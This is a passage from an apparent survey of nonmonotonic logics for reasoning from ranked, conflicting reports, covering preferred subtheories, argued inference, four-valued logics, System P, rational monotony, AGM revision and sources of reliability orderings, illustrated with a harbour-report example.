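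The wording of a report is poor evidence of which row applies, since a busy official may put unrelated facts into one sentence and a liar may take several sentences to tell a single lie. Whoever writes the base should therefore combine claims that would probably be wrong together and separate the others, however the source phrased them. The sensitivity to wording then lets us record a judgement about what causes errors.

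Layered bases can also represent the middle rows. We keep ¬a ∧ b at the second rank and add b, the claim about the grain, as a separate premiss at the fourth. This repetition adds nothing if the whole report is accepted. If the report is rejected, b still counts, but only as a doubtful claim. Under preferred subtheories, we then accept b if nobody denies it and reject it if the customs clerk does.

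A source can also contradict itself. If we combined everything a witness said in a long interview into one premiss, a single slip could make that premiss contradictory and therefore useless. In *A strengthening of the Rescher–Manor consequence relations*, Batens treats an inconsistency in what someone says during a discussion as a sign that the speaker has changed position, perhaps without noticing. On this interpretation, the later statement replaces the earlier one on that point, and we have no reason to discard the rest.

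### Selecting among the consequences of a layer

We could instead leave the division to the logic, by replacing the premisses of each layer with all their consequences. Without some restriction, this fails for the reason that led Ryan to natural consequence. The harbour master's false claim ¬a entails ¬a ∨ ¬b, which together with the radar log would count against his own claim about the grain.

Relevance logics, which require a connection between premisses and conclusion, do not solve the problem, because the standard ones still allow the step from ¬a to ¬a ∨ ¬b. Belnap later proposed a different relation, conjunctive containment. *Minimising disjunctive information* (2010) argues that this is open to the objection Belnap had raised against Rescher, and instead combines a basic relevance logic, First Degree Entailment, with W. V. O. Quine's notion of a prime implicate.

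A *clause* is an atom, a negated atom, or several of these joined by "or". A prime implicate of a sentence is a clause that follows from it and from which we cannot remove any part without losing this property. Verhoeven (2001), in *All premises are equal, but some are more equal than others*, uses a similar idea to handle ranked layers. Her *prioritised adaptive logics* follow classical logic except where a conflict prevents it. For each layer, starting at the top, we do the following:

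1. Find the clauses that follow from the layer as a whole.
2. Discard every clause that contains all the parts of a shorter one.
3. Accept the remaining clauses that are compatible with what we have accepted from higher layers.

The harbour master's layer yields ¬a and b. The clause ¬a ∨ ¬b also follows, but we discard it because it contains ¬a. We then reject ¬a because it contradicts the log, and accept b. The result is the same whether the harbour master reported ¬a and b in one sentence or two.

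Verhoeven gives two versions of the third step. On the *reliability strategy*, we reject every clause that belongs to a minimal conflict with the higher layers. On the *minimal abnormality strategy*, we find each largest selection of clauses that is compatible with the higher layers and accept whatever follows from every one of them. The customs officer said that the ship did not carry both grain and coal, and the less reliable docker said that it carried both. On the reliability strategy, we reject both of the docker's claims. On the minimal abnormality strategy, we conclude that the ship carried at least one of the two cargoes, as we did with ordered theory presentations.

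Conclusions in these logics are provisional, as in Roos's deduction process. Each line of a proof records the clauses it depends on. We mark the line as withdrawn if a conflict discredits one of those clauses, and remove the mark if further reasoning resolves the conflict another way.

Pooling a layer can lose conclusions, because it ignores who said what. Suppose the log records that the ship sailed north. In the next layer, a watchman says that it did not, and a pilot says that if it sailed north, it passed the lighthouse. Nobody disputes the pilot's statement, and preferred subtheories let us conclude that the ship passed the lighthouse. Verhoeven gives an abstract example of the same form, in which none of her logics yields this conclusion. The pilot's statement is equivalent to "the ship did not sail north or it passed the lighthouse". This contains the watchman's claim, so in her logics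 we discard it as a weaker version of that claim, and then reject the claim itself because of the log. If we move the pilot's statement down one layer, we can again conclude that the ship passed the lighthouse.

The method also ignores any layer that contradicts itself. In the harbour example it ignores the three letters, and we conclude that the ship sailed north with grain and that there was fog. But if a fourth letter of the same rank had said that the cook was well, we would lose that too. Verhoeven suggests using a paraconsistent logic to get some information from such layers. She recommends her logics for cases where the implications of the premisses matter but their formulation does not. When several sources of equal rank give reports, the formulation often does matter.

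### Judging each claim by its best argument

Benferhat and colleagues propose *argued inference*, which does not select premisses beforehand. An argument for a claim is a consistent set of premisses that entails the claim and needs every premiss to do so. Its weight is again that of its least certain premiss. We accept a claim if some argument for it outweighs every argument against it.

To test a claim, we go down the layers until the premisses so far provide an argument for the claim or for its denial. If they provide an argument for only one of the two, we accept that one. If they provide arguments for both, we accept neither. With the same weights as before, the harbour example gives these results:

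| Claim | Best argument for | Best argument against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship sailed north | 0.9 | 0.7 | Accept |
| It carried grain | 0.7 | None | Accept |
| There was fog | 0.5 | None | Accept |
| The captain was ill | 0.3 | 0.3 | Undecided |
| It sailed north and carried grain | None | 0.7 | Accept the denial |
| It sailed north and there was fog | 0.5 | 0.7 | Accept the denial |

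We accept that the ship sailed north and that it carried grain, but not that it did both. The log supports the first claim and the harbour master's report supports the second, and no consistent set of premisses contains both reports. Benferhat and colleagues do not see this as a major drawback, because we sometimes believe two compatible things for conflicting reasons. They recommend that a system using this rule give the argument for each answer, so that the user can decide whether to combine the answers. A user who sees that the claim about the grain comes from the harbour master, whom the log contradicts about the course, can ask what might have caused the error.

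But argued inference does not only withhold the combined claim; it accepts its negation. If the ship did not sail north, as the harbour master says, then it did not both sail north and carry grain, and there is no argument that it did both. We therefore accept "it sailed north", "it carried grain" and "it did not do both". Benferhat and colleagues acknowledge that accepted claims can be jointly inconsistent in this way, although no two of them ever contradict each other.

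The fog is a more serious problem, because nobody disputes it. The argument that the ship sailed north in fog has only the fisherman's weight, 0.5, while the harbour master's denial of the northward course has a weight of 0.7. Although the log has already defeated this denial, the denial still defeats a conclusion that depends on the log. This cannot happen in Roos's logic, because a withdrawn premiss can no longer undermine others.

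This case is also a counterexample to Proposition 11 in the same article, under which we accept everything that follows from the free premisses together with those that survive the cut-off. The log survives the cut-off and the fisherman's report is free, but we do not accept what follows from the two together. Argued inference is therefore safer for questions about single claims than for questions about combinations of them.

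Dividing the harbour master's report does not solve the problem. The claim that the ship sailed north with grain then has a weight of 0.7 on both sides and remains undecided, and the result for the fog does not change.

Benferhat and colleagues also propose recording two weights for each claim, one for the best argument in its favour and one for the best argument against it. Conclusions drawn from a disputed claim are then disputed too. Suppose an undisputed rule with weight 0.8 says that if the ship sailed north, it passed the lighthouse. If the claim that it sailed north has weights of 0.9 for and 0.7 against, the claim that it passed the lighthouse has 0.8 for and 0.7 against. If the rule's weight were only 0.5, the second claim would have 0.7 on both sides, and we could not conclude whether the ship passed the lighthouse.

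### Keeping the contradiction

Belnap also developed a logic with four truth values: true, false, both and neither. "Both" represents conflicting information and "neither" a lack of information. In *Four-Valued Logics for Reasoning with Uncertainty in Prioritized Data*, Arieli uses these values to draw conclusions from ranked bases. A valuation satisfies a sentence if it gives it the value "true" or "both". If one source reports *a* and another reports *¬a*, we can satisfy the two reports by assigning "both" to *a*.

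This blocks the last step of the proof of explosion, because when a has the value "both", a ∨ k and ¬a are satisfied even if k, "the king is dead", is simply false. To avoid assuming conflicts where there are none, Arieli considers only valuations that satisfy the whole base and give the value "both" to a minimal set of atoms, meaning that no other valuation satisfying the base gives "both" to just a proper subset of them.

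Arieli argues that maximal consistent subsets misrepresent the base. The base {p, ¬p} has two such subsets, {p} and {¬p}, and each contradicts a premiss in the base. In *A four-valued approach for handling inconsistency in prioritized knowledge-bases*, Arieli instead chooses a single consistent set of premisses that avoids such contradictions, and reasons classically from it. The version in *Four-Valued Logics* accepts what follows from every suitable set.

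Arieli represents every base as a set of clauses, which loses no generality in his logic. This splits the harbour master's report into ¬a and b, and so adopts the credulous view from the start. If we ignore the ranks, the ship's course and the two illnesses have the value "both". We can still conclude from the undisputed clauses that the ship carried grain and that there was fog.

*Reasoning with maximal consistent signatures* (2024) restores consistency by *forgetting* atoms instead of dropping premisses. We keep a largest set of atoms such that forgetting the others makes the base consistent. If we weaken each harbour report just enough to remove any claim about the course or the illnesses, we again keep the claims about the grain and the fog. But we also lose the radar log's claim about the course, however reliable the radar is.

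With ranks, Arieli's method is to accept all the layers above the first contradiction, and then consider every largest set of the remaining clauses consistent with them. In the harbour example, we accept the log and conclude that the ship sailed north with grain and that there was fog. The claim about the course is now simply true instead of "both", so the ranked method resolves that contradiction in favour of the log. It also avoids the drowning effect.

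However, the ranks make no difference below the first contradiction. If the writer of a fourth-rank letter said there was no fog, we could no longer conclude that there was, even though the fisherman ranks higher. For the same reason, the customs clerk's denial would stop us from accepting the harbour master's claim about the grain. Preferred subtheories, applied to the same clauses, favour the more reliable source in both cases.

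## Which patterns of inference survive

We can also compare the systems by which rules hold whatever the base contains. In classical logic, adding premisses never cancels a conclusion. None of the ordered systems has this property, called *monotonicity*, but they differ in which weaker rules they keep.

Such rules concern what we would believe if we learned something for certain. Let α ⇝ β mean "if α, normally β". In Roos's logic, this holds if β follows once we add α to the base and rank it above every other premiss. Suppose we learn for certain that the ship in the harbour example did not sail north. We then reject the radar log and accept the harbour master's report, so "it did not sail north" ⇝ "it carried grain", although "it carried grain" did not follow before.

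### System P

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, study several sets of rules for this relation. The central one is *System P*:

| Rule | In words |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | If α, normally α. |
| Left logical equivalence | Equivalent suppositions have the same normal consequences. |
| Right weakening | If β normally follows from α, so does anything that β entails. |
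| And | If β and γ each normally follow from α, so does "β and γ". |
| Or | If γ normally follows from α and also from β, it normally follows from "α or β". |
| Cautious monotonicity | If β and γ each normally follow from α, then γ normally follows from "α and β". |

Under cautious monotonicity, a weaker form of classical monotonicity, learning something we already expected does not cancel any conclusion. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) reports that properties of this kind are widely accepted as the "conservative core" of default reasoning.

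Argued inference breaks the And rule, since it lets us conclude separately that the ship sailed north and that it carried grain, but not that it did both. Believing whatever is at least 95 per cent probable also breaks the rule, as in the earlier case of twenty independent reports.

Roos claims that his logic satisfies System P, using a result by Kraus and colleagues about preferences among situations. An α-situation is one in which α is true, and α ⇝ β means that β is true in every α-situation to which no other α-situation is preferred. The relation ⇝ obeys System P if there are finitely many situations, the preference relation is transitive, and no situation is preferred to itself. Roos's preference relation meets these conditions. To transfer the result to his deduction process, however, he relies on the theorem that fails for some partial orderings, such as the one in the story of the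 two shops and the weather. His argument therefore establishes System P for the dominance reading, but not for the deduction process.

The claim is still true of the process, and we can prove it in two steps. We start with a single linear extension, and prefer whichever of two situations satisfies the most reliable premiss on which they differ. If we put α at the top of the list, the premisses we keep are exactly those true in the best α-situations. So β follows if and only if it is true in all of these, and the rules hold for these reasons:

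- The first four rules hold because α is true in every α-situation, equivalent suppositions pick out the same situations, and whatever is true throughout a set of situations is closed under classical consequence.
- For Or, take any best situation among those in which α or β is true. If α is true in it, it is also a best α-situation, so γ is true in it. The same holds for β.
- For cautious monotonicity, suppose β is true in all the best α-situations. These are then also the best situations in which both α and β are true, so γ still follows.

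Next, we combine the linear extensions. Roos accepts a conclusion if it follows on every one of them. New information goes above all the old premisses and does not change their order, so we can use the same linear extensions whatever we learn. Each rule has the form "if these things follow, so does that". If the conditions hold on every linear extension, the result holds on every linear extension too, so the combined relation also obeys the rule. (We have to stipulate that everything follows from a contradictory α. Roos's procedure would skip such a premiss, which breaks Reflexivity.)

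The same proof covers preferred subtheories, since they come from the linear extensions of a ranked ordering.

### Rational monotony

Cautious monotonicity protects our conclusions only against information we already expected. *Rational monotony* also protects them against information on which we had no view:

> If γ normally follows from α, and ¬β does not, then γ normally follows from "α and β".

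Preferred subtheories fail this rule. Suppose that three equally reliable letters say that a ship carried apples (a), barley (b) and coal (c). We then find a customs record, more reliable than any letter, according to which the ship carried either apples and nothing else, or barley and no apples. In symbols, the record is (a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬a ∧ b). It leaves three possibilities:

| Cargo | Letters that are right |
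|---|---|
| Apples only | a |
| Barley only | b |
| Barley and coal | b, c |

We can keep either the letter about apples or the other two, so there are two preferred subtheories. Both imply that the ship carried apples or coal. We cannot conclude that it carried coal, since it may have carried only apples.

Now we learn that there was no coal. This rules out "barley and coal", which was the only possibility better than "barley only". The preferred subtheories then keep either the letter about apples or the one about barley. We can no longer conclude that the ship carried apples or coal, although nothing we believed before ruled out there being no coal.

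Each linear extension obeys rational monotony. If the letter about barley comes first, we conclude that there was coal. The news then contradicts that conclusion, so the rule does not protect "apples or coal". If the letter about apples comes first, we conclude that there were only apples, and the news changes nothing. But when we combine the extensions, we conclude "apples or coal" without concluding "coal", and the news makes us lose "apples or coal" on some of the extensions. The earlier proof does not extend to rational monotony because the rule requires that some sentence does *not* follow, and a sentence can fail to follow from all the extensions together even though it follows on some of them.

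Counting inference also loses "apples or coal", but it still passes the test. The two letters initially outweigh the one, which gives the conclusion that the ship carried barley and coal. The news contradicts this conclusion, so the rule does not apply. Benferhat and colleagues prove that counting inference satisfies rational monotony in general, whereas preferred subtheories fail even a weaker form of it.

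Counting satisfies rational monotony because it sorts all situations into levels. The best α-situations are those on the highest level that contains any. If β is true in some of them, those are the best situations in which α and β are both true, so whatever is true in all the best α-situations is true in them too. Cut-off inference also satisfies rational monotony, because it sorts situations into levels by the weightiest premiss that is false in each. Preferred subtheories do not produce levels, because "barley and coal" is better than "barley only", but "apples only" is not comparable with either.

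Ordered theory presentations fail for the same reason. Each letter names a single cargo, so it has no smaller part to keep, and the example works as before. Ryan shows that his consequence relation satisfies weak forms of monotonicity, cut and reflexivity, but not the strong forms. The weak forms are defined using an operation that revises an ordered theory by a new sentence.

The harbour example shows why strong reflexivity would be too strong a requirement. The harbour master's report is in the ordered theory, but the theory does not imply it. However, a consistent sentence placed above everything else always follows. If that sentence already followed from the theory, placing it at the top does not change which situations are unbeaten, so we lose no conclusions, as a weak form of monotonicity requires, and gain none, as a weak form of cut requires.

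### The postulates for belief revision

Philosophers have studied the same questions as *belief revision*, the theory of how to change one's beliefs on learning something new. Its standard rules are the AGM postulates, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. They apply to a *belief set* K, which contains every logical consequence of its members, and cover three operations. *Expansion* adds a sentence α and all the consequences of K and α together, even if the result is contradictory. *Revision* adds α but removes enough old beliefs to avoid contradiction. *Contraction* removes α without adding its negation.

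*Belief Revision and Default Reasoning* (Nebel, 1991) lists eight postulates for revision. In Roos's logic, K is the set of conclusions, and we revise it by adding a premiss α ranked above all the others.

| | Postulate for revising K by α | Does Roos's logic satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result is a belief set. | Yes |
| 2 | It contains α. | Yes |
| 3 | It contains nothing that expanding K by α would not. | Yes |
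| 4 | If K does not contain ¬α, it contains everything that expanding K by α would. | No |
| 5 | It is contradictory only if α is. | Yes |
| 6 | Equivalent sentences give the same result. | Yes |
| 7 | Revising by "α and β" gives nothing that revising by α and then expanding by β would not. | Yes |
| 8 | If revising by α does not give ¬β, revising by "α and β" gives everything that revising by α and then expanding by β would. | No |

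Roos proves only the first, second and sixth postulates. He explains that the postulates his logic does not satisfy relate revision to expansion, which his logic does not define. But expansion in the AGM sense requires only the belief set, so we can check the remaining postulates.

The fifth postulate holds because the logic never produces a contradictory belief set from a consistent α. For the third, suppose that β follows after we revise by α. On any linear extension, take any situation that is among the best before the revision. If α is false in it, "if α then β" is true. If α is true in it, the situation is also among the best α-situations, so β is true in it, and so is "if α then β". So K already contained "if α then β", and expanding K by α gives β. The same argument proves the seventh.

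The eighth postulate is rational monotony in another form, and the fourth is the special case in which we have learned nothing beforehand. The fourth fails if we put the customs record in the top layer of the base and the letters below it. K then contains "apples or coal" but not "coal". If we expand K by "there was no coal", we can conclude that the ship carried apples, but we cannot conclude this if we revise K instead.

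The same example shows why adding a premiss cannot serve as expansion. If we add "there was no coal" at the rank of the letters, the letter about coal contradicts it, so we do not believe it. If we add it above everything else, we believe it but lose "apples or coal", whereas an expansion should keep every old belief. Roos explains that the postulates for expansion are stated without reference to the reasons for our beliefs. We believed "apples or coal" because it followed from each of two incompatible selections of letters, one of which depended on there being coal.

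Contraction is harder still. Roos considers withdrawing the least reliable premiss of every argument for α. This would require changing the logic and would be possible only after deriving all the arguments. Even then, it would satisfy only what Roos calls the most trivial postulates.

One pattern that fails is the rule that contraction adds no new beliefs. Suppose we have only the harbour master's report and the customs clerk's lower-ranked denial that the ship carried grain. To stop believing that the ship did not sail north, we withdraw the harbour master's report. Nothing now contradicts the clerk, so we come to believe that the ship carried no grain.

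### Entrenchment and revision by priorities

In the AGM theory, *epistemic entrenchment* serves as the reliability ordering. As Boutilier explains in *What is a Default Priority?*, one sentence is no more entrenched than another if we are at least as willing to give it up. Entrenchment ranks every sentence of the language. If A entails B, A cannot be more entrenched than B, because giving up B forces us to give up A too.

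A reliability ordering does not have to rank a sentence at least as high as the sentences that entail it. Suppose a pilot says that a ship sailed north with grain, and a less reliable letter says only that it sailed north. The letter's sentence follows from the pilot's but ranks below it as a premiss. This does no harm, because the rank reflects how reliable the letter is, not how firmly we should believe that the ship sailed north.

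Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that the operations satisfying all the AGM postulates are exactly those we can derive from an entrenchment ordering. But such an ordering can require far more information than a ranking of premisses. Nebel (1992), in *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision*, points out that one has to rank the longest "or" sentences that follow from the base, each of which excludes exactly one situation. The harbour example has six premisses, but its five atoms give 32 such sentences. Twenty atoms would give more than a million.

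Nebel instead revises a base whose premisses have priorities. To revise it by α, we put α above the top layer and accept what follows from every preferred subtheory. In Nebel's example, a suspect says he went swimming at the beach. We saw that the sun was shining, and firmly believe that swimming at the beach in the sun gives people a tan. When we find that he has no tan, we keep the general rule and what we saw, and conclude that he lied.

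Nebel proves that this method satisfies the first seven postulates but not always the eighth, and that it satisfies all eight if each layer contains a single premiss. This agrees with what we found for linear extensions. The fourth postulate, which Roos's logic fails, holds here because Nebel defines the belief set K differently, as everything that follows classically from the whole base. If the base is inconsistent, K contains every sentence, including ¬α, so the condition of the fourth postulate is never met. The postulate then holds trivially and does not restrict how we reason from conflicting reports. If the base is consistent, Roos's logic satisfies it too.

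Priorities and entrenchment can also be combined. Nebel's *Base Revision Operations and Schemes* (1994) shows how to generate an entrenchment ordering from a prioritised base. Boutilier goes the other way and interprets the priority of a default rule as the entrenchment of the corresponding "if … then" sentence. But he then uses these priorities to construct preferred subtheories, because inference directly from the entrenchment ordering handles inherited properties badly, as with Tweety's wings.

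### Whether failing a rule is a fault

Lehmann and Magidor argue in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that any reasonable procedure for non-monotonic inference should satisfy rational monotony as well as System P. A version of the Bizet and Verdi example with a third composer supports their view. In the course notes *RG FormEp Session 1*, a friend tells a newcomer to opera that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French, and the newcomer later learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. If we treat the friend's three claims as equally reliable premisses, we have to give up the claim about Verdi or the one about Bizet, but we can still conclude that Satie is French.

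Suppose we then learn that Satie is a compatriot of Bizet and Verdi, which we had no reason to rule out. We can now keep either the claim about Verdi or the claims about Bizet and Satie. Using preferred subtheories, we can no longer infer that Satie is French. Using counting inference, we still can, because the second option keeps two claims and the first keeps only one.

If the friend's errors are independent, counting is right. Suppose each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and French and Italian are the only possible nationalities and equally likely beforehand. The probability that Satie is French is then 80 per cent both before and after we learn that all three are compatriots, so learning this gives us no reason to drop the conclusion that he is French.

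If the friend took both French names from one doubtful list, however, the two claims are right or wrong together. In that case, the probability that Satie was French had already fallen to 50 per cent when we learned that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. It was therefore a mistake to conclude from preferred subtheories that he was French, and rational monotony would have preserved that mistake.

In the cargo example, it is right to drop the conclusion "apples or coal" on learning that there was no coal, even if the letters' errors are independent. Suppose each letter is right 70 per cent of the time and the three possible cargoes are equally likely beforehand. Learning that there was no coal lowers the probability of "apples or coal" from 77 per cent to 50 per cent. Yet if we first accepted "apples or coal" without accepting "coal", rational monotony requires us to conclude that the ship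 carried apples, even though barley is now equally likely.

Systems that fail rational monotony also have a more general defence. Lehmann and Magidor prove that the relations satisfying both System P and rational monotony are exactly those that come from situations sorted into levels. A reasoner who cannot compare some of the sources can therefore satisfy the rule only by acting as if the missing comparisons were available. Roos's logic avoids this by accepting only what follows on every linear extension, so its failures of rational monotony can reflect uncertainty about which ordering is correct. This defence is weaker when we know that the sources are equally reliable and independent, because counting inference then uses information that preferred subtheories do not use.

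A method can also satisfy every rule without being good. Cut-off inference satisfies rational monotony but discards the undisputed report of fog. *Full meet revision* is even more extreme, keeping only α and its consequences whenever α contradicts K. If we believed that a ship had sailed north in fog and then learned that it had not sailed north, using this method would make us give up our belief about the fog as well. Nebel notes that full meet revision is unreasonable even though it satisfies all eight postulates.

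A failure of cautious monotonicity would be harder to excuse. Suppose we believe that there was fog and that the ship sailed north, and a perfectly reliable witness then confirms the fog. If this made us give up our belief about the course, we would be abandoning it because something we already believed had turned out to be true, which no gap in the reliability ordering could justify.

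## Where the reliability ordering comes from

All the systems compared so far take the reliability ordering as given. In the harbour example, somebody has already decided that the radar log is more reliable than the harbour master, and the harbour master more reliable than the fisherman. This decision determines much of what we conclude, so it matters who makes it, on what evidence, and whether we should change it when the sources contradict one another.

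### Ranking sources and ranking claims

The ranks can come from a ranking of the sources or, if the sources are equally reliable, from experts who rank their own claims, as Benferhat, Dubois and Prade point out in *An overview of inconsistency-tolerant inferences in prioritized knowledge bases*. Ranking the sources only requires comparing them with one another, but it treats everything a source says as equally reliable. Experts' rankings of their own claims are finer, but we can combine them only if the scales are *commensurate*, meaning that we know how a grade on one expert's scale compares with the grades on another's.

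The postman and the milkman from the story of the two shops show what can go wrong. Suppose the postman is "certain" that the butcher's was shut and "fairly sure" that the bakery was open. The milkman is "certain" that the bakery was shut and "fairly sure" that the butcher's was open. What we conclude depends on how the milkman's "certain" compares with the postman's words:

| The milkman's "certain" is | Bakery | Butcher's |
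|---|---|---|
| level with the postman's "certain" | Shut | Shut |
| level with the postman's "fairly sure" | Undecided | Shut |
| below the postman's "fairly sure" | Open | Shut |

The top row assumes that "fairly sure" also means the same to both men. The two men say the same things in every row, yet the conclusion about the bakery changes from "shut" to "open". If we do not know how their words compare, we can conclude only that at least one shop was shut, as before.

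We could find the right row by checking the men's track records. If the postman's "fairly sure" has been right 80 times out of 100 and the milkman's "certain" only 70 times, the bottom row applies. But anyone with such records can also weigh the reports by probability. Ranks are most useful when there are no records, which is also when a common scale is hardest to establish.

A source may also be better on some subjects than on others. Ebrahimi (2017), in *Source-Sensitive Belief Change*, therefore treats each input as a pair, a claim and its source, and assigns a reliability to the pair. The only condition is that if one claim by a source entails another by the same source, the entailed claim is at least as reliable. For example, a pilot's claim that a ship sailed north is at least as reliable as the same pilot's claim that it sailed north with grain. The condition does not determine how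 the pilot's reliability compares with anyone else's.

In Ebrahimi's system, we add a claim to our beliefs if its reliability is above the minimum, even if it contradicts them, because the underlying logic is paraconsistent. We remove a belief at a source's request only if the request's reliability exceeds the belief's entrenchment. A mediocre source can therefore make our beliefs contradictory but cannot make us drop a firm one. All reliabilities lie on a single scale where any two values can be compared, so the system assumes that the problem of the postman and the milkman has been solved. Ebrahimi explicitly leaves the task of calculating reliabilities to another field.

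### Newer reports and older ones

The easiest ordering to obtain is the order in which the reports arrived. In *Relevance Sensitive Non-Monotonic Inference on Belief Sequences*, Chopra, Georgatos and Parikh represent a person's beliefs as a list of sentences and add each new sentence at the end. In one of their examples, the list is p, then ¬p ∧ ¬q, then p ∨ q. These could be three messages, the first saying that the bridge is open, the second that neither the bridge nor the ferry is open, and the third that at least one of them is.

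After the second message we stop believing that the bridge is open. The third restores that belief by removing the second, just as the radar log restored the customs clerk's report by removing the harbour master's. A reasoner who stored only current beliefs would have lost the first message before the third arrived.

Chopra and colleagues order the sentences by how closely they relate to the question, and use recency only to break ties. Suppose an older message says that the bridge is open and the ferry is running, and a newer one says that the museum is open and the ferry is not running. If someone asks whether the bridge is open, we consult the older message first and answer yes. For the museum, we consult the newer one first and also answer yes. But if someone asks whether both are open, the messages are equally relevant, so the newer one excludes the older and we have no answer. As with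 argued inference, we cannot always combine the separate answers. Chopra and colleagues find this plausible, since people often think about unrelated matters separately. They also note that the trustworthiness of the sources could replace recency.

The same choice arises in the theory of repeated revision. If each new sentence ranks above everything before it, ten revisions give us a base with ten layers, the newest on top. Liberatore (2018), in *Belief Integration and Source Reliability Assessment*, says that repeated revision is therefore the same as merging sources of differing reliability, and credits the point to Delgrande, Dubois and Lang. Recency is then one possible ordering among many, and we need a reason to choose it.

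We have good reason to prefer the later report when the world changes, as when somebody moves the plant from the air duct to the table, or when a source corrects itself. For a fixed past event, the order in which reports arrive is usually no evidence of which is right. If we ranked reports by recency, we would believe the harbour master about the ship's course if his report reached us a day after the radar log, but the log if his report came a day before it.

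How well an AI agent's memory handles conflicting claims can depend heavily on information about their reliability. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compares keeping the newest claim with updating by Bayes' rule. When every claim had the same reliability, keeping the newest did slightly better, scoring 73.5 against 67.1. The researchers then estimated each claim's reliability from the speaker's wording, with "maybe" lowering it and "definitely" raising it. With these estimates, Bayesian updating scored 100 on conflicts between claims of different reliability, while keeping the newest claim and keeping the most frequent one each scored 25 or less. Estimating reliability from wording raises the problem of a common scale again, since some speakers say "definitely" about everything.

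### Reliability statements as premisses

Suppose Peter tells you that he saw your girlfriend Anne at dinner with John, and Anne says that she was at home. You trust them equally. Then you learn that Anne has a twin sister, Mary, who is going out with John. You now believe Anne, because you can see how Peter made his mistake.

In the systems described so far, somebody would have to move Peter's report down the ordering from outside the logic. Brewka uses this example in *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies* to argue that the logic itself should make this change. He gives each premiss a name, so that other premisses can state which of two named premisses is more reliable. Like any other premisses, these statements can conflict and we may have to give them up.

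The conclusions come from repeated rounds:

1. Ignore reliability, take all the maximal consistent subsets of the base, and collect whatever follows from every one of them.
2. Look for statements about reliability in this collection. Keep only the subsets that we can build, premiss by premiss, using an ordering that agrees with those statements.
3. Collect whatever follows from all the remaining subsets, and go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

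Each round can only exclude subsets, so the collection never shrinks. The final collection is the *least fixed point*, the smallest set of conclusions that another round would leave unchanged.

Take a base of five premisses:

- Premiss 1 (the radar log): the ship sailed north.
- Premiss 2 (the harbour master): it did not.
- Premiss 3 (a surveyor): premiss 1 is more reliable than premiss 2.
- Premiss 4 (a clerk): premiss 2 is more reliable than premiss 1.
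- Premiss 5 (an auditor): premiss 3 is more reliable than premiss 4.

| Round | Remaining subsets | Premisses in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 3, 5}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5} | 5 |
| 2 | {1, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 5} | 3, 5 |
| 3 | {1, 3, 5} | 1, 3, 5 |

The auditor settles the dispute between the surveyor and the clerk, and the surveyor's statement then determines the ship's course. Without the auditor, the process would stop after the first round and the course would remain undecided.

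Brewka chose this method because the more obvious one, looking for a subset of the premisses that we could build using an ordering that agrees with the subset's own statements about reliability, can find none. Suppose there are only two premisses, and each states that the other is more reliable. To keep either one we would have to prefer the other, so no subset qualifies. With the repeated rounds, we can conclude only that one of the two is more reliable, not which.

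A base can also contain general policies. In another of Brewka's examples, Peter tells you something at ten and John denies it at eleven. You normally prefer newer information, but you consider Peter more reliable than John and care more about the source than the time. All of this goes into the base as premisses, and you end up believing Peter. You can therefore reject new information in favour of old, which violates one of the AGM postulates. Brewka counts this as an advantage, because otherwise our beliefs would always depend on the order in which we received the information.

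Another postulate that fails says that learning a new statement may add only beliefs entailed by that statement together with our earlier beliefs. Suppose we have two contradictory reports and no ordering between them, so we believe neither. If we then learn that the first is more reliable, we come to believe it, even though the new statement and our earlier beliefs do not entail it. The postulate forbids this, but evidence about a source should be able to change whether we believe its report.

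The system reduces the need for an ordering from outside but does not remove it. A policy is an "if … then" sentence, so it can be contraposed. A policy of preferring the more reliable source, combined with a refusal to prefer Peter's claim, would therefore imply that Peter is not more reliable. Brewka blocks this inference by adding a premiss, which must be supplied from outside, that ranks the facts about sources above the policies.

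Another difficulty arises when a source vouches for its own reliability. If the harbour master adds that his report is more reliable than the log, and nothing in the base contradicts this, every maximal consistent subset contains his claim. His report then prevails over the log on the course. Giving the claim a low rank would not help, because an undisputed premiss is kept at any rank. We would need a more reliable premiss that denies it.

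### Trying out orderings

Sometimes we know nothing about the sources. From November 2005 to September 2006, Wikipedia had an article on Porchesia, a nonexistent Mediterranean island said to have 300,000 inhabitants. The articles on the Mediterranean did not mention it, but their writers were also of unknown reliability. Liberatore gives this example and proposes assuming an ordering, merging the reports according to it, and checking whether the result supports the assumption.

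In the simplest version, we assume a division of the sources into reliable and unreliable ones and construct preferred subtheories with the reliable sources in the top layer. We then call a source reliable if everything it said is consistent with the result. If this gives a different division from the one we assumed, we reject the assumption.

Liberatore's example is a mayor who consults three experts about a landslide. Akai says the ground at the foot of the slope is stable. Bialetti says it is unstable and that the sliding mass is not large. Connors says the ground is stable and the mass is not large. The mayor announces that he trusts Akai and Bialetti but not Connors. He accepts Akai's claim that the ground is stable and Bialetti's claim that the mass is not large, and builds a retaining wall. The wall fails, and journalists point out that his decision agreed entirely with Connors, whom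 he distrusted, and contradicted Bialetti, whom he trusted, about the ground.

The mayor could also have accepted that the ground was unstable. That agrees with Bialetti but contradicts Akai, so it does not fit his announcement either. If we test all eight ways of dividing the three experts into reliable and unreliable, only two pass: Akai and Connors are reliable and Bialetti is not, or the reverse. This shows that the mayor's position was incoherent, but not whether the ground is stable.

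This limit applies generally if we accept a division whenever at least one of its merging results supports it. Liberatore (2016) shows in *Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment* that the accepted divisions then together yield exactly the maximal consistent subsets of the reports, which we would also get without considering reliability.

A stricter test requires *every* merging result to bear out the division. The divisions that pass are those in which no further source could join the reliable ones. This can yield something new, as the three letters in the harbour example show. Write the third letter as two premisses from one source, ¬d (the captain was well) and ¬e (the mate was well):

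| Who was ill | Letters that are wholly right |
|---|---|
| Both | The two reporting an illness |
| Only the captain | The one about the captain |
| Only the mate | The one about the mate |
| Neither | The one denying both |

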